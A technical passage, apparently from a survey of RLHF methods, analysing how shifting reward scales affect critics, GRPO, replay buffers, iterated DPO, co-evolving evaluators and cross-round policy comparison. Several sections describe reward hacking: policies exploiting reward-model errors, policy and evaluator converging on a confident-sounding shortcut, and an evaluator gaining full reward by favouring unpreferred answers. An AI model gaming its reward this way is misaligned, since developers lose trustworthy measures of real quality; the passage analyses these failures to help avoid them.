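The same equation allows a faster correction when the developer knows that a refit has only changed the units. If every new score equals a + k × the old score, the developer can convert all the critic's predictions immediately by replacing σ with kσ and μ with kμ + a, while leaving w and b unchanged. van Hasselt and colleagues warn against changing the statistics without compensating in the last layer, because there is usually little reason to think that all the other predictions were wrong, but after a pure change of units every prediction does need converting.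 If the critic's target includes the KL penalty, the developer must also multiply β by k so that the penalty changes units along with the scores. This correction doesn't work for a re-ranking, because no single a and k relate the new scores to the old ones.

### Scoring answers against others to the same prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

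If four answers to one prompt score −1, 0, 1 and 3, their average is 0.75 and their advantages are −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 2.25. Subtracting the average cancels any constant that a refit adds to all four scores, even if the refit adds different constants for other prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation of 1.48 gives −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52, which would be the same if the refit had doubled every score. GRPO thus removes both the zero point and the spread within each prompt, and it has no learned value predictions that could become stale. If a refit changes the ranking of the answers, however, their advantages change and so does the policy update.

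Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one prompt's four answers score 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, and another's score −2, −2, 2 and 2. Both groups get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Judges would prefer the better answers only 52% of the time in the first group, compared with 98% in the second, yet both groups get equal weight in training. If the small differences in the first group come from errors in the reward model, training reinforces those errors as strongly as it would real differences in quality.

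When the KL penalty is a separate term, the division also changes the penalty's effective weight. Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation s has the same effect as keeping the original scores and multiplying the penalty coefficient β by s. With β at 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.005 for the first prompt and 0.2 for the second. As training makes a policy's answers to a prompt more alike, s tends to shrink, which weakens the penalty on that prompt relative to the original scores.

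Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, used a variant that subtracts the average but skips the division. This preserves the size of the differences between scores, including any stretch in the scale. In their reasoning tasks, a fixed program marks answers right or wrong, so the scale can't stretch, and a group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong has no effect on the policy. Learned scores are hardly ever exactly equal, so a group of nearly identical answers would have little influence without the division but full influence with it.

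### Relabelling stored rewards

So far the policy has learned only from fresh outputs, all scored by the current reward model. This is called on-policy training, and Christiano and colleagues chose it partly because it copes with changing rewards. Off-policy algorithms, which are common in robotics, save experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. They need less new experience, but each stored reward comes from the reward model that was current when the reward was saved.

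When stored outputs keep their scores from earlier reward models, even a shift in the zero point can reverse a ranking. Suppose output C is stored with a score of 1. A refit then lowers all scores by 0.75, and the policy produces a new output E that is half a point better than C. The new model gives E a score of 0.75 and would give C 0.25. If C keeps its old score of 1, it ranks above E in the stored data, although both reward models would score E higher.

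The critic also needs a larger correction, because in robotics it usually predicts the sum of all future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, lowering the reward at every step by 0.75 lowers the long-run total by 75. If an episode can end early, shifting every reward by a constant also changes the best behaviour, since a bonus at every step favours longer episodes.

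In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solve the labelling problem by rescoring all stored experience each time they update the reward model. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with ten runs per condition. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and an initial period of free exploration improved it further. They attribute the gain from rescoring to greater robustness to changes in the reward model.

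This ablation shows that old labels can do harm, but not whether their units or their content caused it. Their content seems the more likely cause, because the first reward models had seen few comparisons and presumably misjudged many movements. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reports that PEBBLE's reward model originally ended in a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. The units could still shift, but only within that range.

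*B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated judges by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), compared PEBBLE with an on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both used the same exploration phase and chose comparisons the same way, and PEBBLE did better in most environments. But the two methods use different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the difference in performance can't be attributed to relabelling alone.

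In a narrower test, Muslimani and Taylor filled the store with poor behaviour, mostly from a robot moving at random, and labelled all of it with zero reward. Normally they replaced these labels with the reward model's scores after each update. When they left the labels at zero throughout training, a simulated walking robot performed worse. They suggest that the zeros were slightly wrong and that relabelling gradually corrected them. The reward model in this test learned from numerical ratings, which fix the zero point and the unit, so the result is weak evidence about the scale that comparisons leave undetermined.

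Relabelling is still in use. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, train a traffic-light controller on comparisons made by a language model, and rescore all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. This precaution takes little compute when the reward model is small. Relabelling corrects the data but not the critic's parameters, which reflect the old labels until further training changes them.

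### Rewards that change every episode

In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained teams of simulated agents on a task reward plus a shaping reward, a smaller signal meant to guide learning. During training, a language model adjusted the shaping reward by turning an operator's instructions into weights for five features, such as speed and avoiding collisions. The system stored the last 5,000 episodes, and no condition relabelled their rewards when the weights changed.

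In a task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, the team succeeded 74.4% of the time without a shaping reward. When the language model changed the shaping weights after every episode, success fell to 15.2%. Smoothing the weights, by moving them a fifth of the way towards each new set, raised success to 86.7%, and holding them constant within long phases gave 84.1%. All figures are averages over five seeds. The shaping reward was only about 5% of the size of the task reward, so most of the drop came from a small but unstable term.

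Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse to stale labels in the store, a critic that could not keep up, and the loss of a mathematical guarantee that fixed shaping rewards don't change the best policy. Smoothing that moves the score a fifth of the way to its new value each time absorbs 89% of a lasting change within ten episodes, a very short time for a store of 5,000. Old labels from lasting changes of instruction must therefore have remained in the smoothed runs too, yet those runs did well. Smoothing mainly removes random variation between the language model's replies, which suggests that this variation caused much of the collapse. In single-seed trials, moving a tenth of the way ended at 42% success and moving halfway ended at 85%, with no clear pattern, so the choice of smoothing factor needs caution.

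The harm also depended on the task and the algorithm. With a simpler way of combining the agents' value estimates, the unstable weights lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between seeds. In a food-gathering task that the agents almost never solved without shaping, even weights that changed every episode raised success from 0.1% to 95.0%. A useful reward can evidently be much better than no guidance, even when it keeps shifting.

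### The missing test of units alone

None of these experiments separates a change in the reward's scale from a change in what it measures. Keddouri and colleagues' weights changed which behaviour earned more reward, Muslimani and Taylor's frozen labels were wrong, and PEBBLE's successive reward models differed in accuracy as well as scale. *Return-based Scaling* comes closer because it examines reward size itself, but its evidence comes from differences between games rather than a jump during a run.

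Such a test would need no new comparisons. A researcher could freeze one reward model and, at set points in training, add a constant to its scores or multiply them by a known factor. The order of the outputs would never change, so any loss of quality would come from the change in units. In theory, adding a constant should cause a temporary disturbance in a method with a critic and none in GRPO. Multiplying the scores should have no lasting effect if the researcher multiplies β by the same factor. In a method with a store, relabelling should remove most of the damage from either change.

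The test would also need a control run with constant scores, because training can be unstable even when the reward never changes. Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained the original model on them, once in the order the policy had produced them and once in random order. The original order led to more forgetting than random order in all six combinations of model and task. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, average success ended 12.4 points below each problem's best earlier level after training in the original order, compared with 4.3 points after random order. Both runs used the same answers with the same marks, so the shift in the policy's own output was enough to cause the difference.

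Mixing stored successes into training reduced the forgetting. This was simple because a fixed program had marked the answers, so their marks didn't change. If a reward model changes between rounds, developers would have to rescore the stored answers before mixing them in.

### The moving reward in iterated DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit scores can shift as well. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

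r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

DPO treats the current policy as if it were the best one for some reward, and adjusts the policy until that implied reward fits the comparisons. Lambert stresses that DPO is therefore learning a reward model at its core. The last term of the implied reward is the free constant for each prompt, so, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes, it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

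Without that constant, an answer's implicit reward measures how much more likely it has become than under the reference policy. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes the usual form of iterated DPO, in which each round's final policy becomes the reference policy for the next. When the reference is replaced, π and ρ are identical, so every answer's implicit reward returns to zero. With β at 0.1, an answer that became ten times as likely in the first round ends that round with an implicit reward of 0.23. If its probability then doubles in the second round, it ends that round with a reward of 0.07. The second number measures only the second round's change, so the drop doesn't mean the answer has lost value. Adding the two rewards gives the total relative to the original model, 0.30.

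Rewards also add up in the policy when each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. If judges' preferences stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is the same as a single round would produce with the rewards multiplied by k, or equivalently with β divided by k. If outputs A and C start equally likely, C scores 2 points higher, and β is 1, C's share rises from 88% after one round to 98% after two and 99.8% after three, although judges would still prefer C only 88% of the time.

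Whether this is desirable depends on how reliable the comparisons are. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) argues that, with a perfect source of preferences, each round brings the policy closer to the optimal one, which it defines as having probabilities proportional to e^r. By the calculation above, a policy that starts from equal probabilities with β at 1 reaches that optimum after one round, overshoots it in the next, and eventually concentrates on the highest-scoring answer. That would be acceptable if this answer were the best, but further rounds would also amplify any error in the comparisons.

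Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterated DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model supplied the preferences, and they reversed 10% of the labels at random. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the decline to errors passed from each reference policy to the next. The steady weakening of the penalty would produce a similar decline, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Their remedy is a reference policy that blends the parameters of all earlier policies. This could help with both problems, since it passes on less of the latest policy's errors and stays closer to the starting model.

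Developers can instead use the original model as both the starting point and the reference in every round. All the implicit rewards then share one reference policy, which makes them easier to compare between rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this setup over repeated cycles of DPO, and neither of the two personality traits it reports for the setup grew stronger.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) explains that a fixed reference policy has a drawback too, because training can stall when good answers are very unlikely under it. Suppose training raises the probability of a preferred answer from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 4.6, which gives a predicted preference of 99%. The loss is then close to zero and the pair has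 almost no further effect on training, although the policy will practically never write the preferred answer. Updating the reference policy resets the gap and lets training continue.

Some versions of iterated DPO get their comparisons from a reward model's scores. In the version that *REBEL* (2024) uses as a baseline, the policy generates two answers, and the loss uses only which one scored higher. Shifting or stretching the reward model's scale therefore has no effect, but the label reverses if the two answers switch rank. REBEL itself trains the policy to match the size of the score difference. This distinguishes a slight improvement from a large one, but if a refit doubles all the scores, the target change in the policy also doubles.

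## Evaluators that are updated together with the policy

Some training systems update the evaluator, which supplies the reward, every few steps while the policy is learning, because a frozen evaluator goes out of date as the policy's outputs change. But these updates also keep changing the reward for the same output, so the policy never trains for long on one scale.

### Counting wins against other answers

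A reward can change even if nobody retrains anything. Suppose a language model picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and an answer's reward is the number of other answers it beats. The reward can then change whenever the answers it is compared with change.

In *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding an answer for each comparison it wins, because such judges are poor at scoring answers individually. When they trained a judge to grade single answers, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, which left little room to separate answers of similar quality. In one version of their method, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and the judge compares each with the other seven. In the other, the judge compares each answer with eight answers that a frozen reference policy wrote in advance. Each win adds 0.1 to the answer's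 reward.

They argue for freezing the opponents because this keeps the reward stationary. If the opponents come from the current policy, an update that improves the policy also improves the opponents, so the reward for an unchanged answer falls. In their derivation, the gradient of the average reward has one term for shifting probability towards better answers and a second for the change in the opponents, which is zero when the opponents are frozen.

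The reward for an unchanged answer does fall. An answer one point better than its opponents wins 73% of the time, but only 50% once they are equally good and 27% once they are a point better. But this affects the policy less than the derivation suggests. When an answer and its opponent come from the same policy, the average chance of winning is one half, whatever the policy. The average reward is therefore constant, so its full gradient is zero and the two terms cancel. Training still works because algorithms such as GRPO leave out the second term, treating the opponents as fixed and adjusting only the probabilities of the answers being scored.

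Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better of two answers is more likely than the other to beat any given opponent, so new opponents change the spacing of the rewards but not their order. The order can change if the judge's preferences are circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A gets a higher reward than B when most opponents resemble B, and a lower one when most resemble C.

Frozen opponents have a different weakness. Once the policy nearly always beats them, comparisons against them no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. The table shows how often each of two answers, scored one point apart, would win as the policy improves. The frozen opponents score 0, and the current-policy opponents score halfway between the two answers.

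| Scores of the two answers | Wins against frozen opponents | Wins against current-policy opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 38% and 62% |
| 2 and 3 | 88% and 95% | 38% and 62% |
| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 38% and 62% |

With eight frozen opponents and independent verdicts, both answers in the last row would win every comparison, and so tie, 82% of the time. The few losses would then have too much influence. If one answer in a group of eight loses a single comparison, it gets a reward of 0.7 and the others get 0.8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into advantages of −2.65 and +0.38, even if the loss was the judge's mistake.

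The experiments don't settle whether frozen opponents are better than opponents drawn from the current policy. The baseline used the judge's probability that an answer beat a single opponent from the current policy. With an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasoned before answering, the baseline won 35.8% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval2 benchmark. Counting wins within the group raised this to 38.7%, and frozen opponents raised it to 39.4%. Most of the gain came from counting wins, with opponents that still changed with the policy. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, counting wins within the group did better than frozen opponents, at 36.4% against 35.8%. The two versions also differ in how many opponents they use and how varied those opponents are. A direct test would draw eight separate opponents from the current policy and change nothing else.

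Adding more frozen opponents helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, and performance sometimes fell slightly with 256 opponents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that so many answers from one policy become repetitive. A developer could replace the opponents whenever the policy wins nearly every comparison, but rewards from before and after the replacement would be on different scales.

### Rewards from a classifier

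In adversarial reward learning, a classifier learns to score target outputs above the policy's outputs, and the policy trains on those scores. The target outputs may be an expert's moves in a game or a stronger model's answers. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, train the classifier with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the target output as the winner of every comparison. They prove that the best-fitting score is

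r(x, y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

where τ is the probability of the answer under the target, q its probability among the policy outputs in the comparisons (the negatives), and c(x) the usual free constant for each prompt.

In their example, a teacher model gives answers of kind A 80% of the time and kind B 20%, while the student does the reverse. A then scores 2.77 points above B. By the same formula, the gap falls to 1.39 when the student gives each kind half the time, and to zero when it matches the teacher. If the student overshoots to 90% A, B scores 0.81 points higher. The method therefore depends on scores changing as the student changes. If a developer held the first scores fixed, training would keep pushing the student towards A after it had matched the teacher, and only the KL penalty would stop it.

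The drift still causes trouble for the reinforcement learning. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, trained policies to imitate eight recorded games, and noted that the critic's predictions come from earlier classifiers. Each time they updated the classifier, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its rewards on the sample that had just trained it, and used them to re-centre and rescale all rewards until the next update. Because the mean and standard deviation stay fixed between updates, a policy that improves can earn above-average rewards. Recalculating them on every batch would reset the average to zero.

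Rescaling removes changes of units between classifiers, at least on that sample, but not changes in ranking. It could also become harmful once the policy's play closely resembles the expert's, because the true differences in reward are then close to zero and rescaling would magnify the classifier's errors, as it can in GRPO.

Tucker and colleagues also trained the classifier on several recent batches of the policy's play instead of only the latest. In a simple game of catching falling blocks, this brought the largest improvement, and the best versions came close to the expert. In the racing game Enduro, it let the policy score some points, while the baseline scored none and the expert scored over 400. These comparisons varied the amount of data, the image encoding and, in the simpler game, whether the classifier received the player's actions, but not the rescaling, so its contribution is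 unknown.

### Old outputs as persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. If every negative example comes from the latest policy, the classifier stops training on any fault missing from the policy's current answers, although the policy may produce that fault again. They therefore draw half of each of the classifier's batches of 256 comparisons from a pool of the most recent 4,096, which covers about 16 steps. The policy still learns only from fresh answers.

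Suppose the student currently gives A 20% of the time, but the pool contains equal numbers of A and B. The combined negatives are 35% A, and the gap between A and B is 2.01 points instead of 2.77. A still ranks above B, but the reward is less sensitive to what may be a passing change in the student. The pool also creates a lag. If the student has just reached the teacher's 80% while the pool is still evenly split, A scores 0.77 points above B, which pushes the student past the target until the pool catches up. The paper's theory predicts more accurate rewards only if the pool reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

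The teacher's answers came from GPT-5 Chat, and the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Judges rated the students' answers 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on average with the pool than with current negatives alone, on a scale where 50 means as good as a reference answer. Ratings were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, judge and benchmark, but these combinations share prompts, so they aren't independent tests. In one run of 748 updates, the classifier's accuracy on the student's latest answers fell below chance once with the pool and six times without it. This accuracy depends on the student as well as the classifier.

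The researchers scored the same answers to 128 prompts with the final classifier from each method. The average rank correlation within a prompt was 0.80, so the two classifiers differed in their rankings as well as their units. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Reward models that learn from the policy's answers

Reward models can also adapt to the policy during ordinary preference training. R2M (Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (its internal representation of a text). As the policy changes, so do the hidden states, and the reward model adapts without new preference labels. An answer's score therefore depends on which version of the policy supplies the hidden states, so a developer would need that version as well as the reward model to reproduce an old score.

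*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested R2M as a baseline for its own method, SAVE, which it compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed reward model. R2M raised the win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard from 30.2% to 32.6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy, but the win rate fell from 2.2% to 1.9% with a 3-billion-parameter policy.

SAVE retrains the reward model on the policy's answers without new judgements. A second output of the reward model, the value head, predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. Answers that score above this prediction count as good, and those below it count as bad. The reward model then trains to move the two groups to opposite sides of the prediction. Early in training, a filter removes answers that score too close to the prediction. If all the remaining answers to a prompt are on one side, the algorithm skips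 that prompt.

The loss changes the scale unevenly. Take outputs A, B, C and D, which score −1, 0, 1 and 3, with a predicted average of 0.75. Once the filter has relaxed enough to admit all four, C and D are good and A and B are bad. For the good answers, the loss is

−½(r(C) + r(D)) + log(e^0.75 + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

Its gradient is −0.39 for C and +0.31 for D. If training could adjust each score separately, it would therefore raise C and lower D, even though D is the best answer. The corresponding loss for the bad answers pushes B down more than A. The scores within each group move closer together, and no single shift and stretch would recover the old scores.

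Even so, SAVE improved the reward model slightly. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% when it trained on the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers, and to 76.7% with the smaller policy. Further training on a fixed set of preferences instead raised it to 76.4%. When only the reward model was updated and the policy was frozen, accuracy was 76.5% with the larger policy and 76.4% with the smaller one, so updating the policy too added 0.8 and 0.3 points.

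The method is also fragile. Accuracy fell to about 69% when the researchers replaced the value head's prediction with each group's actual average score. One likely reason is that some answers always score above their group's average and others below it, so the algorithm labels some good and others bad even if all are equally good. The learned prediction lets the algorithm skip many of those groups.

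Policies benefited from SAVE's reward model even when the two were not trained together. On AlpacaEval2, against GPT-5.2 and with a correction for length, the larger policy won 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% when trained alongside SAVE, and 54.2% when trained afresh on the finished reward model. For the smaller policy, joint training left the Arena-Hard result at 2.2% and lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval2 win rate from 24.4% to 21.6%, while training afresh on the finished model produced 2.6% and 27.7%. SAVE avoided the problem that McKinney and colleagues found with HalfCheetah, where new policies failed when trained on a reward model that had been trained alongside another policy. This may be because SAVE's reward model had already learned from a broad set of preferences.

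### Evaluators that rewrite their criteria

An evaluator can also adapt by changing its criteria. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent train a language model to write weighted yes-or-no criteria that separate the answers in a set. A second, frozen model checks each answer against the criteria, and the score is the weighted share that the answer meets. The same answer could score 0.8 in one set and 0.3 in another because the criteria differ. This doesn't necessarily harm training, since GRPO compares answers only within a set, but average scores can't show whether the policy is improving.

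The criteria writer earns a reward for criteria that divide the answers. If a share p of the answers pass, the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest when half pass and zero when all do. Swapping every pass and fail would leave this reward unchanged but reverse the scores, so the writer also trains on lists of answers whose correct order is known. Average accuracy on six evaluator benchmarks was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked lists and 52.7% without the reward for dividing answers. The ranked lists mattered less than the theory might suggest, perhaps because the original model could already judge quality reasonably well. A single comparison can't show what would happen over many rounds without the ranked lists.

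To compare old and updated evaluators, the researchers trained a first evaluator on the original policy's answers and used it to train a better policy. They then continued training that policy in two ways, once with the first evaluator and once with a version updated on the better policy's answers. The updated evaluator led to larger gains on all four writing and chat benchmarks, but it had also received more training. A control evaluator given extra training on the original policy's answers improved less and sometimes got worse, which suggests that the fresh answers mattered. The test is incomplete because the researchers did not train a policy with this control evaluator.

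In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine when to update the evaluator. They first alternated between policy and evaluator training on a fixed schedule. The share of prompts for which every answer got the same reward stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. Those prompts contributed nothing to the policy's training. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% at step 500 to 61.0% at step 1,000.

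When a group of answers to a prompt receives similar rewards, RACE checks whether the answers are also similar. If they are, it skips the prompt. If they differ, it attributes the problem to the criteria and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for evaluator training. RACE switches from training the policy to training the evaluator when too many groups have uniformly high rewards, and switches back when the evaluator stops improving. It did better than the strongest fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested.

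RACE rewards the evaluator according to how clearly new criteria separate the saved pair in the direction of the old scores. This is a weakness when the old scores were tied, because an arbitrary rule then determines which answer counts as better, and the full reward requires a margin of only 0.05. The evaluator can therefore earn the full reward by favouring an answer that no judge preferred.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses outside evidence at every update. Its policy answers questions by running several searches, and the evaluator writes three criteria for each step and scores it. The evaluator's loss trains the step scores to add up to the final result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty on the criteria stops the evaluator from reducing this loss with meaningless text. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, ARCO answered 42.8% of HotpotQA questions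 correctly, compared with 41.0% for the best alternative and 38.0% for a version that used the same three criteria at every step. With a Llama policy, fixed criteria lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. These ablations support writing new criteria for each step, which is different from updating the evaluator's parameters.

### Shortcuts shared by the evaluator and the policy

The main argument for joint updating is that a frozen evaluator loses its ability to distinguish among the policy's answers. Experiments with DynamicRubric and RACE support this argument. The main risk is that the evaluator and the policy converge on a feature that earns high scores without making answers better.

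Suppose a reward model gives an unjustified bonus to answers that sound confident. The policy learns to sound confident in every answer. Each new comparison is then between two confident answers, so the bonus cancels and even perfect judges provide no signal to remove it. Keeping older, less confident answers in the comparisons would provide that signal. The problem is worse if the evaluator creates its own labels, because each update can treat the bonus as evidence of quality. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a related failure in a simpler method that pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When both are correct, training still widens the gap between them, and the reward model learns superficial differences.

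The designs differ in how much evidence reaches the evaluator from outside this loop.

| Design | What changes during policy training | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Win counts with current-policy opponents | The opponents | A frozen judge |
| Persistent negatives | The classifier | The teacher's answers |
| SAVE | The reward model | None after its initial preference training |
| DynamicRubric | The model that writes criteria | Ranked answers and a frozen checker |
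| RACE | The model that writes criteria | A frozen judge |
| ARCO | The criteria and the scores | Whether the final answer is correct |

Frozen judges and checkers limit how far the evaluator can drift, but the policy can still exploit their mistakes. The DynamicRubric paper warns that its policies may learn to satisfy the checker's particular preferences and that repeated training can amplify shared biases.

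Training can also make a system better at problems it produces itself but worse at others. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which one role wrote faulty programs and another repaired them. The system got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing bugs written by people.

Batjargal and Tomuro trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short Python problems. Unit tests supplied the reward, so its meaning could not change. One run used only this reward. The other also trained the model to choose the better of two programs and, with 20 times the weight, to repair failed ones. All the training updated the same adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model.

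After five iterations, the joint run's KL divergence from the original model was 0.082, 34 times the other run's 0.0024. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, the other run solved 79.6%, the same as before training, and the joint run solved 77.1%. Between the joint run's first and sixth iterations, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 70%, while its HumanEval result fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. The average length of the programs used in training also fell, from 185 tokens to 86.

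The difference on HumanEval after five iterations is about four problems in a single pair of runs, so the divergence and the shorter programs are stronger evidence that something went wrong. The joint run also made more updates, which could explain some of the change. Because the tests set the reward and most of the extra training was on repairs, the study provides little evidence about evaluators that drift. It does suggest that learning to evaluate and repair programs can interfere with learning to write them when all three tasks share one adapter. Batjargal and Tomuro recommend trying separate adapters. DynamicRubric already trains the policy and the criteria writer as separate copies of a model. RACE improved on its baselines with a single model in both roles, so sharing parameters doesn't always cause this problem.

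## Comparing policies from different rounds

Suppose the policy's answers average 1.2 on the reward model in round 3 and 0.9 on a refitted reward model in round 4. The drop of 0.3 is no evidence that the policy got worse, because each refit can move the zero point. If the round-4 reward model gives the round-3 policy's answers an average of 0.2, the policy has gained 0.7, but if that average is 1.5, the policy has lost 0.6. To measure progress, a developer needs something the rounds have in common, such as one reward model that scores both policies or an opponent that both have been compared against.

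### Rescoring every round with one reward model

The easiest method is to save the policy from each round, have every policy answer the same prompts, and score all the answers with one reward model. The zero point then cancels out of the comparison, even if it differs between prompts. But the developer still has to choose the reward model, and that choice can determine the result, as in this invented example.

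| | Round-3 reward model | Round-4 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Round-3 policy | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Round-4 policy | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Each reward model scores the policy that trained against it higher. This could happen without any progress if each policy had learned to exploit the errors of its own reward model. It could also happen if the round-4 policy is better but writes answers that the round-3 reward model never learned to judge. If the round-3 reward model had also scored the round-4 policy higher, that would be stronger evidence of progress, but only if the policy had been restarted between rounds. Otherwise, the round-4 policy would have trained against both reward models.

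A reward model that no policy has trained against doesn't have this bias. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. The check needed no new human judgements, but the researchers warn that the two models may share errors. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *CHARM* that several reward models overrated certain policies relative to human votes, and that the overrated policies had all been through preference training. Policies from later rounds have had more of this training, so this kind of error could look like progress.

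Average scores can also mislead even when the reward model stays the same. If a new policy scores half a point lower on 90% of prompts and 10 points higher on the rest, its average rises by 0.55, but its predicted win rate under the reward model is only 44%. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting how often the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt. Like a reward model's accuracy, this win rate doesn't depend on the reward's units.

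The win rate can still be inflated. Before the launch of Meta's chatbots, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the win rates from the reward models were 53.6% to 57.6%. After launch, the twelfth version had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, but one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Its reward-model win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning, and try to keep the win rate below 65%. That limit is based mainly on one failure, so it may not apply to other projects.

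### Comparing each round with a fixed opponent

Human judges can instead compare each round's policy with a frozen early one. Ziegler and colleagues regularly tested the current policy against the original model, and Bai and colleagues likewise measured their ratings relative to the initial model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy with win rate p scores log(p / (1 − p)) points above the frozen one, and the difference between two rounds' scores is the progress between them.

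The opponent, the judges' standards and the mix of prompts all have to stay the same. A product name doesn't guarantee an identical opponent, so LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on the public leaderboard, rated the March and June versions of GPT-4 separately.

A fixed opponent becomes less useful as the policy improves. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the log odds is about

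1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

For 1,024 comparisons, the number in each of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tests, this gives:

| Win rate | Expected losses | Log odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 256 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 102 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| 96% | 41 | 3.18 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 10 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

At high win rates, the estimate depends on a small number of losses. Ziegler and colleagues' policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the original model on 96% of Reddit posts. Suppose a later policy would beat this policy 55% of the time, a gain of 0.20 points. Its win rate against the original model would rise only to 96.7%. With 1,024 comparisons for each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two results would be 0.24, which is larger than the gain. If judges compared the two policies directly, 1,024 comparisons would give a standard error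 of 0.06, and the gain would be more than three standard errors from zero. Comparing each policy with the original model would take about 14,500 comparisons per policy to reach the same precision.

(The formula counts independent comparisons. In these tests three people judged each pair of summaries and the majority decided. Counting their votes as 3,072 separate comparisons would make the standard error look too small, because people judging the same pair tend to agree.)

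An opponent of similar strength gives much better precision. Nie and colleagues compared their early versions with GPT-4o, whose replies judges still preferred overall. The win rate rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh, where the standard error is close to its minimum. But a policy that keeps improving eventually needs a new opponent, and the developer then has to connect the results against the two opponents.

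### Linking each round to the last

A developer can also compare each policy with the one before it and add up the log odds. Consecutive policies are usually close in strength, so each estimate is precise, but the errors build up. With about 400 comparisons per pair, each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and the sum of nine independent estimates has a standard error of √9 × 0.10 = 0.30. If every policy beat its predecessor 55% of the time, the tenth would be 1.8 log-odds units above the first. That corresponds to a predicted win rate of 86%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 92%. Using the same 3,600 comparisons to compare the first and tenth policies directly would reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

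Direct comparison keeps this advantage even when one policy is much better than the other. Suppose a third policy lies halfway between them, and the developer can either compare them directly or split the same number of comparisons between the two links through the third policy. The links give the smaller standard error only if the better policy would win more than about 96.5% of direct comparisons.

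Biases build up faster than random errors because they don't cancel. If judges slightly favour longer answers and each policy writes longer ones than the last, a bias of 0.05 points per link adds up to 0.45 over nine links.

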